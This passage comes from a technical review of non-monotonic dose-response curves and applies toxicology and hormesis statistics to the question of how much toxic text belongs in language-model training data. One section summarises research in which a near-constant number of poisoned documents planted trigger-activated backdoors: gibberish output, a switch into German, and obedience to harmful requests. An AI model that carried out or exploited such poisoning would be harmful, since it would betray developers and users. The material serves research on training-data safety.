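| Weight of newborn rats exposed to bisphenol A | Inverted U | 58.8% | 45.9% |
| Sperm count of rats exposed to bisphenol A | U | 48.2% | 0% |

For sperm count, about half of the experiments simulated with Monte Carlo sampling produced U-shaped curves and the rest produced rising ones, while all of those simulated with Latin hypercube sampling produced rising curves. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the values evenly, which presumably keeps each simulated experiment closer to the published averages and would make the percentages more extreme.

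Neither percentage is the probability that the true curve turns. All 10,000 simulated experiments start from the observed averages, so if one average is too high by chance, they are all likely to repeat the error. One data set, on an enzyme in the brains of mice given acetonitrile, scored 100% for non-monotonicity but failed the checkpoint on outlying doses. More and colleagues conclude that there is no gold standard for testing these curves and that different methods can give conflicting answers.

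### Whether a turn needs a mechanism

More and colleagues consider biological plausibility as important as statistics when monotonic and non-monotonic curves fit the data about equally well. The case for caffeine is strong partly because its mechanisms are known. At low doses, it stimulates movement by blocking one receptor for adenosine, a signalling chemical in the brain. At high doses, it also acts on other targets, and its stimulating effect declines. The atropine and scopolamine result is plausible for similar reasons, and EFSA had already allowed for it when setting a safe dose.

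Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues (2015), in *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors*, went further and made plausibility the last step of a decision tree. An assessor first checks the study's quality and rejects the study if it has three or fewer doses, including the control. The assessor then applies a statistical test or, if the data do not allow one, a points system that rewards more doses, larger effects, significant differences from the control and replication. A turn that passes these steps but has no plausible mechanism counts only as "suspected". Using a version of the points system, Lagarde and colleagues rated 82 of 148 reported turns as at least moderately plausible. This is a far higher share than passed the six checkpoints, although the two reviews also covered different data.

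Zoeller and Vandenberg object to requiring a mechanism before accepting that a curve turns. Working one out can take decades. Nearly 40 years after a ban on the production of polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of industrial chemicals, researchers still debate how they damage the nervous system, but few doubt that they do. Regulators also accept monotonic curves without asking for a mechanism. If they ask for one only when a curve turns, an assessor could dismiss a statistically sound result because its cause is unclear.

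That objection is a convincing argument against a fixed requirement. A mechanism can still be useful evidence when the statistics are inconclusive, but only if someone has tested it separately. Otherwise it adds little, because explanations are easy to invent after the fact. The idea that two opposing processes produce a U in training data also adds little unless it is tested separately, since it could explain almost any turn.

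### The dispute over bisphenol A

The disagreement is sharpest over bisphenol A. Vandenberg, Zoeller and others have argued that non-monotonic curves are common for chemicals that interfere with hormones, and that standard safety tests are badly designed to find them. Most of these tests use only three treatment doses, which Zoeller and Vandenberg consider too few to establish a curve's shape.

CLARITY-BPA, a large US research programme, tested a much wider range of doses, and its laboratories did not know which samples came from treated animals. In 2020, Montévil and colleagues used its data to report a non-monotonic effect on mammary gland structure in 21-day-old rats. Their statistical model included a step, a sudden jump in the response, between doses of 25 and 250 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

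More and colleagues reanalysed these results and disagreed. Their main objection was that Montévil and colleagues appeared to have placed the step where they saw a jump in the data. Testing for a pattern in the same data that suggested it will find the pattern too often. More and colleagues first tested whether the dose groups differed at all. Of the measures they examined, only the variation in the gland's width differed significantly (p = 0.03); the p-value for the gland's thickness was 0.06. They then found no trend across doses with a straight line (p = 0.76), a quadratic (p = 0.23) or the more flexible curves that toxicologists normally use. A still more flexible curve did reach p = 0.03, but they judged that it was fitting noise. They concluded that the 25-microgram group alone accounted for the difference and that, without replication or a biological explanation, it was reasonable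 to assume no dose response.

More and colleagues are right that a step chosen from the data cannot be tested on the same data as if it had been planned. Their own tests also have limits, because a quadratic can easily miss a narrow peak or a sudden jump, and a p-value of 0.23 does not show that the curve is flat. The experiment is best read as suggesting a turn without confirming it. A new study could set the location of the step in advance and test more doses near 25 micrograms. They say that replication could change their conclusion, and they accept that another chemical, the phthalate DEHP, may have a non-monotonic effect on testosterone after birth.

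In comments on EFSA's draft, the Endocrine Society (2021) stressed that harm at low doses and non-monotonic curves are different things. EFSA's later decision on bisphenol A supports this distinction. Despite its doubts about the turn, EFSA did not treat low doses as safe. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) cut EFSA's tolerable daily intake from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000-fold reduction, because of an effect on immune cells in mice.

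### The upturn in the 4chan results

The same tests apply to the experiment in which Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning or DPO, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text increased, then rose slightly at 20%. The table compares the fall from the 0% arm to the lowest score with the rise from there to the 20% arm. The last column gives the largest standard deviation between seeds at which the rise would be significant at the 5% level, assuming each published score is the average of two seeds.

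| Treatment and test | Fall | Rise | Rise as share of lowest score | Rise as share of 0% score | Largest seed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ToxiGen | 11.98 | 2.46 | 9.2% | 6.3% | 0.96 |
| DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | 16.65 | 2.95 | 22.7% | 9.9% | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | 1.82 | 0.75 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | 2.22 | 0.61 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.24 |

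To derive the last column, let s be the standard deviation between seeds. The average of two seeds has a variance of s²/2, so the difference between two arms has a standard error of √(s²/2 + s²/2) = s. Five arms with two seeds each provide five degrees of freedom for estimating s, so significance requires a t-value of 2.57. For DPO on ToxiGen, the rise is significant only if s is below 2.46/2.57, or 0.96 points on a 100-point scale. Li and colleagues do not report the spread of these scores, so we cannot tell whether the rise is significant.

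Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a turn, because it assumes the lowest arm was chosen before the results were seen. If toxicity really levelled off from the 10% arm onward and s was 2 points, the rise from the lower of the 10% and 15% arms to the 20% arm would be at least as large as the one on ToxiGen about 18% of the time by chance.

The initial fall after DPO is much better supported. On ToxiGen, the five arms would differ significantly overall if s were below about 3.1 points, so the result could pass the first checkpoint but fail the second. After fine-tuning, even the overall difference would be significant only if s were below about 0.45 points.

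None of the four curves clearly passes the third checkpoint. Without the 20% arm, both ToxiGen curves only fall, and the two Real Toxicity Prompts curves rise by at most 0.17 points between 10% and 15%, too little to count as a turn. The four upturns are also not independent evidence, since they presumably come from the same pretrained models. If the two models at 20% happened to be unusually toxic, all four curves could turn up together. Li and colleagues also trained models with 25% 4chan text but did not include them in these results. Scores for those models would show whether the rise continues.

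The upturn after DPO is at least 6% and passes the fourth checkpoint, while the upturn after fine-tuning is about 2% and fails. EFSA's wording does not make clear whether the 5% threshold refers to the control group's response or to some other baseline, but the results are the same for both baselines in the table. The fifth checkpoint has no obvious equivalent here, because nobody has established how steep such a curve can realistically be for a language model. All four curves have exactly two directions, as the sixth checkpoint requires.

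Lind and Mehlum's test gives stronger support for a turn, but that support is doubtful. For the five published scores in each row, the p-values are 0.08, 0.009, 0.03 and 0.02, in the order of the table. Because the test has only averages to work from, it measures how closely the scores follow a quadratic, not how much they vary between seeds, so the tiny upturns after fine-tuning look more certain than the larger one after DPO on ToxiGen. The quadratic formula also creates much of the upturn. If the 20% model had scored 13.19 on Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO, the same as the 15% model, the fitted curve would still turn up, with a p-value of about 0.05. The two-lines test would avoid this problem, but it needs the scores of individual models, and only four models would be available to fit a line through the 15% and 20% arms.

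The steering results are somewhat better evidence of a turn. Toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest at 10% for all three steering strengths, so at least two arms lie beyond the turning point.

Clarke and colleagues' experiment on homeopathic learning produced a far more secure curve. The rate of German answers rose from 0% to 58.7% and fell back to 0%. With three runs at each of these doses, the rise and the fall would both be significant if the standard deviation between runs was below about 29 points. Neighbouring doses also had high rates in the second set of runs, so the peak does not depend on a single arm. The same shape appeared with other languages and another model.

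## Fitting the curve and locating its turning point

The simplest estimate of a dose-response curve's turning point is the dose of the safest arm, but this is rough. If the arms are five percentage points apart and the 10% arm is the safest, the true turning point could be anywhere between 5% and 15%. Fitting an equation to all the arms can give an estimate between the tested doses, but that estimate depends on the equation. Weed scientists have studied this problem closely because some herbicides make plants grow faster at low doses.

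### Two equations for hormesis

The usual starting point is the log-logistic curve. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe it as by far the most widely used dose-response model. For a response y at dose x, it is

y = c + (d − c)/(1 + (x/e)^b)

- d is the response at a dose of zero.
- c is the response that the curve approaches at very high doses.
- e is the dose at which the response is halfway between d and c.
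- b sets how steeply the curve falls.

This curve can only move in one direction. Brain and Cousens (1989), in *An equation to describe dose responses where there is stimulation of growth*, added a term for a benefit at low doses:

y = c + (d − c + f·x)/(1 + (x/e)^b)

The new parameter f is the rate at which the response improves as the dose rises from zero. The benefit, f·x, grows linearly with the dose, while the divisor grows with the dose raised to the power b. If b is greater than 1, the benefit dominates at low doses and the harm dominates at high ones.

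Cedergreen, Ritz and Streibig (2005), in *Improved empirical models describing hormesis*, replaced f·x with a benefit that levels off:

y = c + (d − c + f·exp(−1/x^a))/(1 + (x/e)^b)

The exponential term is 0 at a dose of zero and approaches 1 at high doses, so f is now the upper limit of the added benefit. The parameter a controls how quickly the benefit builds up. In both equations, e is the halfway dose only when f is zero.

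Setting f to zero turns either equation back into the log-logistic curve, so researchers can use f to test for hormesis. They infer a benefit at low doses if f is positive and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The test assumes that the curve would be log-logistic without the benefit. Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser (2023) also caution in *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships* that the size of f is a poor measure of the size of the benefit.

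Both equations describe a response that rises and then falls, so they suit the percentage of harmless replies better than the percentage of toxic ones. If a is fixed in advance, the units of dose can also change the fitted curve. With a = 0.5, the exponential term in the Cedergreen equation is 0.73 if a researcher enters a harmful proportion of 10% as 10, but 0.04 if they enter it as 0.10.

### The best dose and the limit of the benefit

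Weed scientists summarise a hormetic curve with two doses. M is the dose with the greatest benefit, and LDS, the limiting dose for stimulation, is the higher dose at which the response returns to its value at zero dose. For training data, M is the proportion of harmful data that produces the safest model, and LDS is the proportion at which the model is only as safe as one trained on clean data. Between M and LDS, adding harmful data makes the model less safe, but still safer than one trained on clean data.

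As an invented example, take the Brain-Cousens equation with c = 0, d = 60, f = 3, b = 3 and e = 20, where y is the percentage of harmless replies and x is the harmful proportion in percent:

| Harmful proportion | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 60.0% | 73.8% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 60.0% | 45.7% |

Setting y equal to d gives f·x = (d − c)(x/e)^b, or 3x = 60(x/20)³, so x² = 400 and LDS is 20%. Setting the slope to zero gives x³ + 30x² = 4,000, so M is 10%. A developer with this curve would do best to aim for 10%, but any proportion between 0% and 20% would be better than complete filtering.

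Li and colleagues' published scores do not show the dose at which the benefit disappears (the LDS). After fine-tuning and DPO, even the 20% arm was less toxic than the 0% arm, so the LDS, if there is one, is above 20%.

### When the two equations disagree

In *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies*, Belz and Piepho (2012) fitted both equations to 23 root-growth data sets covering four plant species and 15 chemical stressors. They then compared the two estimates of M for each data set.

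| Better-fitting equation | Data sets | Difference between estimates of M |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally good | 8 | Up to 26% |
| Brain-Cousens | 6 | Up to 25% |
| Cedergreen | 8 | 3% to 1,768% |
| Neither | 1 | Not compared |

A difference of 1,768% means that one estimate was almost 19 times the other. If the equations differed that much for harmful training data, the best proportion could be 1% under one and nearly 19% under the other. The largest differences came from gently sloping curves for the herbicide glyphosate, and the Brain-Cousens equation fits curves of that shape badly.

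The usual checks did not reveal the problem. In all eight data sets where the Cedergreen equation was better, the Brain-Cousens equation still showed significant hormesis and appeared to explain at least 87% of the variation in the response. Only plotting the curve against the data showed how poor some of the fits were, so Belz and Piepho advise researchers to inspect the graph as well as the statistics. The two equations' estimates of the greatest response differed by at most 23% in these data sets, so an experiment may indicate the size of a benefit fairly well without showing which dose produces it.

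Which equation works better depends on the data. The Cedergreen equation adequately fitted 35 of the 51 data sets it was designed for, while the Brain-Cousens equation showed no significant hormesis in any of them. In Belz and Piepho's collection of 23 data sets, hormesis was significant in 22 with the Brain-Cousens equation but in only 17 with the Cedergreen equation.

### Five parameters and five doses

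The Brain-Cousens equation has five parameters and the Cedergreen equation has six. Li and colleagues published scores for five doses after fine-tuning and DPO. A five-parameter curve can often pass through five averages exactly, so there is no way to tell whether its shape is right. Testing the shape would require more doses, because more seeds would only make each average more precise.

Researchers often deal with this by fixing some parameters in advance. Belz and Piepho set c to zero throughout and had to fix a in 11 of the 17 data sets where they found hormesis using the Cedergreen equation. This makes fitting possible, but the confidence intervals for M and LDS then omit any uncertainty about the fixed values.

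The position of the doses matters as much as their number. Cedergreen and colleagues recommend at least four or five doses within the range where there is a benefit. The 4chan results include four doses in that range, from 5% to 20%, but none above it, so they provide almost no information about b or c, which describe how the response declines at high doses.

Abbaraju and colleagues had this difficulty with one of their five sets of biochemical measurements, in which the highest dose, 50 micromoles per litre, was too low to suppress the response fully. They could not obtain a reasonable Cedergreen curve for it. The Brain-Cousens equation fitted well but put LDS at 447 micromoles per litre, far above the tested range, and they warn that this estimate is unreliable.

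### Quadratic fits to the 4chan results

With only five doses, a quadratic is a more realistic choice because it has three coefficients. Because a quadratic can create a false turn, the estimates below assume that the curve really turns. For DPO on ToxiGen, the best-fitting quadratic is

toxicity = 39.46 − 1.705x + 0.0592x²

For a quadratic β₀ + β₁x + β₂x², the turning point is −β₁/(2β₂). Here that is 1.705/0.1184, or 14.4%. The other three sets of scores give similar figures:

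| Treatment and test | Estimated turning point |
|---|---|
| DPO, ToxiGen | 14.4% |
| DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | 13.7% |
| Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | 12.4% |

All four estimates are above the 10% that Li and colleagues chose for steering. This is consistent with their choice, because 10% was the best of the doses they tested and steering is a different treatment, which may have a different turning point. The estimates also use the stated doses, which are approximate.

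A quadratic is symmetrical, so its LDS is always twice its turning point. For these four curves it would be between 25% and 29%. Those figures depend on the assumption that toxicity rises as quickly after the turning point as it fell before it, and the data do not extend far enough to check this.

### Fieller's method

The precision of these turning points depends on the noise in each arm, which is unknown. If each published score is the average of two seeds and has a standard error of one point, the standard deviation between seeds is about 1.4 points.

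The turning point is a ratio whose denominator, 2β₂, measures how sharply the curve bends. Ratios are hard to estimate when the denominator might be zero. If the true curve is nearly straight, a tiny change in β₂ can move the turning point a long way or change a U into an inverted U.

The most common way to calculate a confidence interval is the delta method, which treats the ratio as if it changed in a straight line with each coefficient. It always gives a finite interval, with the estimate in the middle. A method that the statistician E. C. Fieller developed avoids this approximation by testing the slope instead of the ratio:

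1. Choose a possible turning point t.
2. Calculate the slope of the fitted curve at that dose, β₁ + 2β₂t, and its standard error.
3. Keep t if the slope is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.
4. Repeat this for every possible t. The values kept form the 95% confidence set.

For DPO on ToxiGen, the slope at 12% is −0.285 points of toxicity per percentage point of 4chan text. With the assumed noise, its standard error is 0.076, so the slope is 3.7 standard errors from zero, which rules out 12% as the turning point. At 13%, the slope is −0.166 with a standard error of 0.090, or 1.8 standard errors from zero, so 13% remains possible. Solving a quadratic equation directly gives both limits of the range of possible turning points.

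The table shows the results for all four sets of scores. The second column is β₂ divided by its standard error, and the bend is significant only if this ratio is above 1.96.

| Treatment and test | β₂ / standard error | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ToxiGen | 5.5 | 12.5–16.3% | 12.9–17.1% |
| DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | 8.6 | 12.6–14.8% | 12.8–15.0% |
| Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | 1.0 | 5.0–20.6% | No limits |
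| Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | 1.4 | 7.0–17.8% | No limits |

After DPO, the turning point on ToxiGen is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and Fieller's method and the delta method give similar intervals. After supervised fine-tuning, the slope is not significantly different from zero at any dose, so Fieller's method cannot rule out any turning point. The delta method still gives finite limits, which make the data look more informative than they are.

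*Ratios*, a guide by the psychologist Volker Franz, and *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) both use a picture to explain why a confidence interval for a ratio can be unbounded. Plotting the numerator against the denominator makes the ratio the slope of the line from the origin to the estimate. An ellipse around the estimate represents its uncertainty, and the confidence set contains the slope of every line through the origin that meets the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical and its slope is infinite. If the ellipse surrounds the origin, the set contains every slope.

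Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that this behaviour is unavoidable because any method that always gives finite limits can fall far short of its stated confidence level when the denominator may be close to zero. His simulations suggest that the delta method is safe if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator's value. Under the assumed noise, the standard error is 18% and 12% of the denominator for the DPO results, but 97% and 72% for the fine-tuning results. Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because the reported intervals would then contain the true value less often than they should.

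The two methods can also disagree when the bend is significant. In *Ratios of Parameters*, Lye and Hirschberg estimated the national income at which sulphur dioxide pollution stops rising and begins to fall. They had 2,314 observations, and the squared term was significant (2.35 standard errors from zero). The estimated turning point was about $12,800 per person. The delta method gave a range of $9,400 to $16,200, while Fieller's gave $10,000 to $26,700. Fieller's range extends past the highest income in the data, $18,100, so pollution might not have started to fall at any income they observed.

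Testing whether a curve turns is connected to estimating where it turns. Lind and Mehlum prove that a quadratic passes their test for a U-shape at the 5% level exactly when the 90% Fieller interval for its turning point lies inside the range of doses.

An assumed error of one point may be too large for the fine-tuning results, because all ten scores lie within about 0.2 points of their fitted curves. Estimating the noise for ToxiGen from that scatter gives a finite 95% Fieller interval, from 10.5% to 23.9%. The interval still extends past the highest dose, and the scatter estimates the noise imprecisely because a quadratic fitted to five scores leaves only two degrees of freedom.

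*Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (2009) proposes another way to measure the uncertainty. A researcher repeatedly resamples the data, refits the curve and records where it turns. The method is easy to explain, but two models per arm would be very few to resample. Franz found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for ratios also fail when the denominator is close to zero.

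### Bounded scores, splines and model averaging

All these intervals assume that the relationship is quadratic, which cannot be true over a wide range of doses. At a harmful proportion of 50%, the curve fitted to DPO on ToxiGen predicts a toxicity score of 102, on a scale that ends at 100.

When the response is a percentage of bad answers, logistic regression avoids this problem. It fits the quadratic to the log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the rate of bad answers, so the predicted rate stays between 0 and 1. The log-odds rise whenever the rate rises, so both turn at the same dose. Lind and Mehlum's test and Fieller's method still work, though only approximately in small samples.

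However, the software must not treat every answer as independent evidence. With 3,000 answers, 30% of them toxic, the standard error from sampling answers alone is 0.84 percentage points, which excludes variation between seeds.

A spline makes weaker assumptions about shape. It joins several short curves smoothly, so a steep fall at low doses has less influence on the shape at high doses. A cubic spline drawn through all five average scores gives these turning points:

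| Treatment and test | Quadratic | Spline |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ToxiGen | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | 12.4% | 12.6% |

For DPO, both spline estimates fall just below the Fieller intervals from the quadratic, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than those intervals. The spline is not necessarily more accurate, because it passes through every score, so it fits the noise as well as the trend.

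Ritz and colleagues recommend choosing a single equation only if established knowledge supports it, and otherwise averaging over several plausible ones. Model averaging weights each equation by how well it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters, and combines their estimates. This would suit training data, where nobody has established the right equation, but five arms are too few to set the weights reliably. The weights are commonly based on Akaike's information criterion, whose small-sample version divides by n − k − 1, where n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters. A quadratic fitted to five averages has a k of 4, counting the noise, so the formula divides by zero.

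Averaging also needs a rule for equations without a turning point. Leaving them out would hide the possibility that no intermediate dose is best. A clearer report would give the total weight of the equations that have a turning point, then the average turning point among them.

A fairly large error in the estimated turning point may have little practical effect, because a smooth curve is almost flat near its lowest point. According to the quadratics fitted to the DPO results, a model trained with 10% 4chan text would score only 1.1 points higher on ToxiGen and 1.3 points higher on Real Toxicity Prompts than one trained at the estimated turning point. By comparison, the best arms scored 12 and 17 points lower on these two benchmarks than the arm with no 4chan text.

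## Carrying a best proportion from small models to large ones

Training a large model is too expensive to repeat at six proportions of harmful data, so it would be useful to find the best proportion with small models and use it for a large one. Li and colleagues caution against doing this with their best proportion, 10%, which came from a model with about a billion parameters.

### What counts as the same dose

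The 10% arm of the 4chan experiment contained about 2.2 billion tokens of toxic text. Suppose a developer wants to give the same dose to a model with 70 billion parameters and plans to train it on 15 trillion tokens. "The same dose" could mean at least three things:

| What stays the same | Toxic tokens | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of toxic tokens | 2.2 billion | 0.015% |
| Toxic tokens per parameter | 156 billion | 1% |
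| Proportion | 1.5 trillion | 10% |

The largest of these doses is almost 700 times the smallest. The middle row sets the dose per parameter, much as toxicologists state doses per kilogram of body weight. The 4chan results give no reason to prefer one row over another, because Li and colleagues trained models of only one size on roughly the same amount of text.

A developer may also have too little harmful text to keep the proportion constant. With only 2.2 billion toxic tokens, reaching 10% of 15 trillion tokens would mean repeating each one almost 700 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem for scarce text that developers want, such as German. Its formula predicts the best share from the length of training and the amount of scarce text, so the best share of the same source can change when training gets longer. However, the formula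 predicts loss and has not been applied to safety.

Even when the model stays the same, a proportion can have a different effect in a larger dataset. In the homeopathic learning experiments, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma on two sets of number lists that were each 2.5% poisoned, with 750 poisoned lists out of 30,000 in one and 2,500 out of 100,000 in the other. Gemma never answered Michael in German after training on the smaller set. With the larger set it did so up to 92% of the time, though only in a single run that also took more than three times as many training steps.

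Batch size also mattered. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never learned the trait when each batch had 16, 32 or 64 examples. With batches of 256, two of three runs reached 24%, although they made fewer updates. Developers often use larger batches for larger models, so batch size is another way a small experiment can differ from the final run.

### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

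The best evidence for counting harmful examples, rather than measuring their proportion, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

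They trained three seeds of every combination. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

These results show how a harmless proportion can become harmful in a larger model. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents were about 0.0014% of the data and had no noticeable effect. The same proportion of the 13-billion-parameter model's data is about 2,170 documents, more than eight times as many as the attack needed.

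The researchers then resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Putting more of them in each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

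All these attacks used triggers, and none of the results is evidence that a larger dose would make a model safer. Toxic forum posts have no trigger. In the trigger-free experiments of *No Safe Dose* and Bao and colleagues, the proportion of harmful data mattered more than the number of different harmful examples. The fixed number of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how much 4chan text a large model should be trained on.

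### A critical share for learning biographies

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a proportion with no effect on a small model could have a large effect on a bigger one. The study tested factual knowledge rather than safety. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and wrote short biographies with varied wording. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

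A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost nothing from them when they made up 10% to 25% of its training data. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When Gu and colleagues held the share constant and varied model size, learning also began suddenly, and smaller models could learn when the share was larger.

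Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but it still learned almost none of them. The training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of the share.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A model can store only so much, so training should fill it with whatever reduces the overall loss most. Suppose the loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity and C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces this loss by about αA·M^(−α−1). If biographies make up a share r of the data and each fact appears with frequency p within them, the biographies are worth learning only when

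r·p > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1)

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. For small r, the critical share is therefore proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)).

To test this, the researchers made some biographies much more common than others and found the lowest frequency at which models of each size learned them. The theory predicted that this frequency would fall in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. In three families of published models, larger models also reliably recalled facts about less popular Wikipedia topics, but the minimum popularity needed fell with size at a different rate in each family.

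This power law is close to the poisoning result because developers often increase training data in proportion to model size. The necessary number of appearances then stays nearly constant. If a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text, and the necessary frequency falls by a factor of 14, the necessary number of appearances falls by only about 30%.

The two experiments differ when model size is fixed. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text had little effect on the poisoning attacks, but the 70-million-parameter model did not learn biographies that made up too small a share of its data, even after thousands of repetitions. This may be because a rule such as "write gibberish after this phrase" takes up far less capacity than 320,000 biographies.

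The amount of distinct information in the data also matters. When Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero. Keeping only a quarter of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, raised accuracy to 23.5%. Keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, but at 62.5% it fell back to near zero. By analogy, if toxic text makes up 10% of the training data, a model could learn something from one repetitive forum that it would not learn from a thousand different sites.

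Nobody has shown that toxicity or misalignment follows this law. But if a model can represent toxicity clearly only when toxic text makes up a critical share of its training data, that share is probably smaller for larger models.

### Evidence that small models can choose mixtures

Developers already choose data for large models by training small ones, called proxy models, to predict what a larger model would do with the same data. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of these methods, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain that the simplest methods assume that data mixtures rank in much the same order for small and large models.

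That assumption held well in work on the open model Olmo 3. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) divided web text into 24 topics and trained proxy models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. They scored each model by how well it predicted correct answers to 52 sets of questions and tasks in mathematics, code and common sense. The rank correlation with the larger models, where 1 means an identical order, was above 0.89 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more but only 0.73 for proxies with one million.

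Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, instead fitted an equation to small models and used it to predict the loss of larger ones. Their simpler version is

loss = E + 1/(ΣCᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here hᵢ is the share of data from source i, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the small models. The last two terms don't depend on the mixture, so a larger model has a lower loss but the same best mixture. In a second version, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

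The researchers fitted both versions to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion. On web text, books and code, the simpler version predicted the larger models' losses more accurately, with errors between 0.3% and 1.2%. On scientific papers, the other version did better. For ordinary loss, assuming that the best mixture stays fixed can work quite well over a fivefold increase in size.

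This is evidence for transfer, but it does not cover the doses that matter most for harmful data. Shukor and colleagues report keeping every source above a minimum share of 10%, so an equation fitted to their mixtures provides little information about whether 0%, 1% or 5% of a source is best.

### Evidence that the best mixture changes

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, argue that model size and data mixture should not be treated separately. They trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and factual text. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as far between the small and large models as between the small and medium ones, while the loss on factual text fell 4.3 times as far. If a growing model divided its extra capacity in constant proportions, the two figures should have been similar.

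In their equation, each kind of data has a loss term that shrinks with model size at its own rate. A simplified case with two sources shows why this moves the best mixture. If r is the share of the first source and M is model size, let

loss = C + K₁/(r^α·M^β₁) + K₂/((1 − r)^α·M^β₂)

Setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = [(K₁/K₂)·M^(β₂−β₁)]^(1/(α+1))

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, M disappears and the best share is the same at every model size. Otherwise, the best share changes with size. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.5, the best share in a small model is 10%, and β₂ exceeds β₁ by 0.1. In a model 100 times as large, the best share is about 13%. If β₁ exceeds β₂ by 0.1 instead, it is 7.6%. A small difference in learning rates between two kinds of data can therefore change the best share noticeably.

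Li, Gu and Zhang fitted their equation to models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose data for one with 55 billion, of which only 1.2 billion are active for any one token. Their mixtures improved benchmark results by up to 3% over earlier methods and took half the resources to find. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) also used small models to predict good mixtures for larger ones, based on a theory in which specialised skills from different sources compete for capacity. Both results suggest that small experiments can be useful even if the best mixture changes with model size, as long as researchers model that change.

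Results from small models may also conflict with one another. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The study trained a 125-million-parameter model on each, using two similar learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model's parameters. The original version was better at the lower rate, but the stricter version was better at the slightly higher rate.

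They explain this by looking at a single update. Its benefit grows in proportion to the learning rate, but another effect, which can work against it, grows with the square of the rate. A dataset that gives the most benefit at low rates can therefore fall behind at higher ones. When they trained small models at a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from well-tuned billion-parameter models. At the usual rate, the rankings disagreed badly.

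Data with different amounts of toxic text might also suit different learning rates. If so, an experiment that uses one rate throughout could find a best proportion of toxic text that holds only at that rate. A very low rate may not solve this for safety tests, because a small model trained at that rate might write too poorly for measurements of its toxicity to be informative.

### Why average loss is a poor guide to safety

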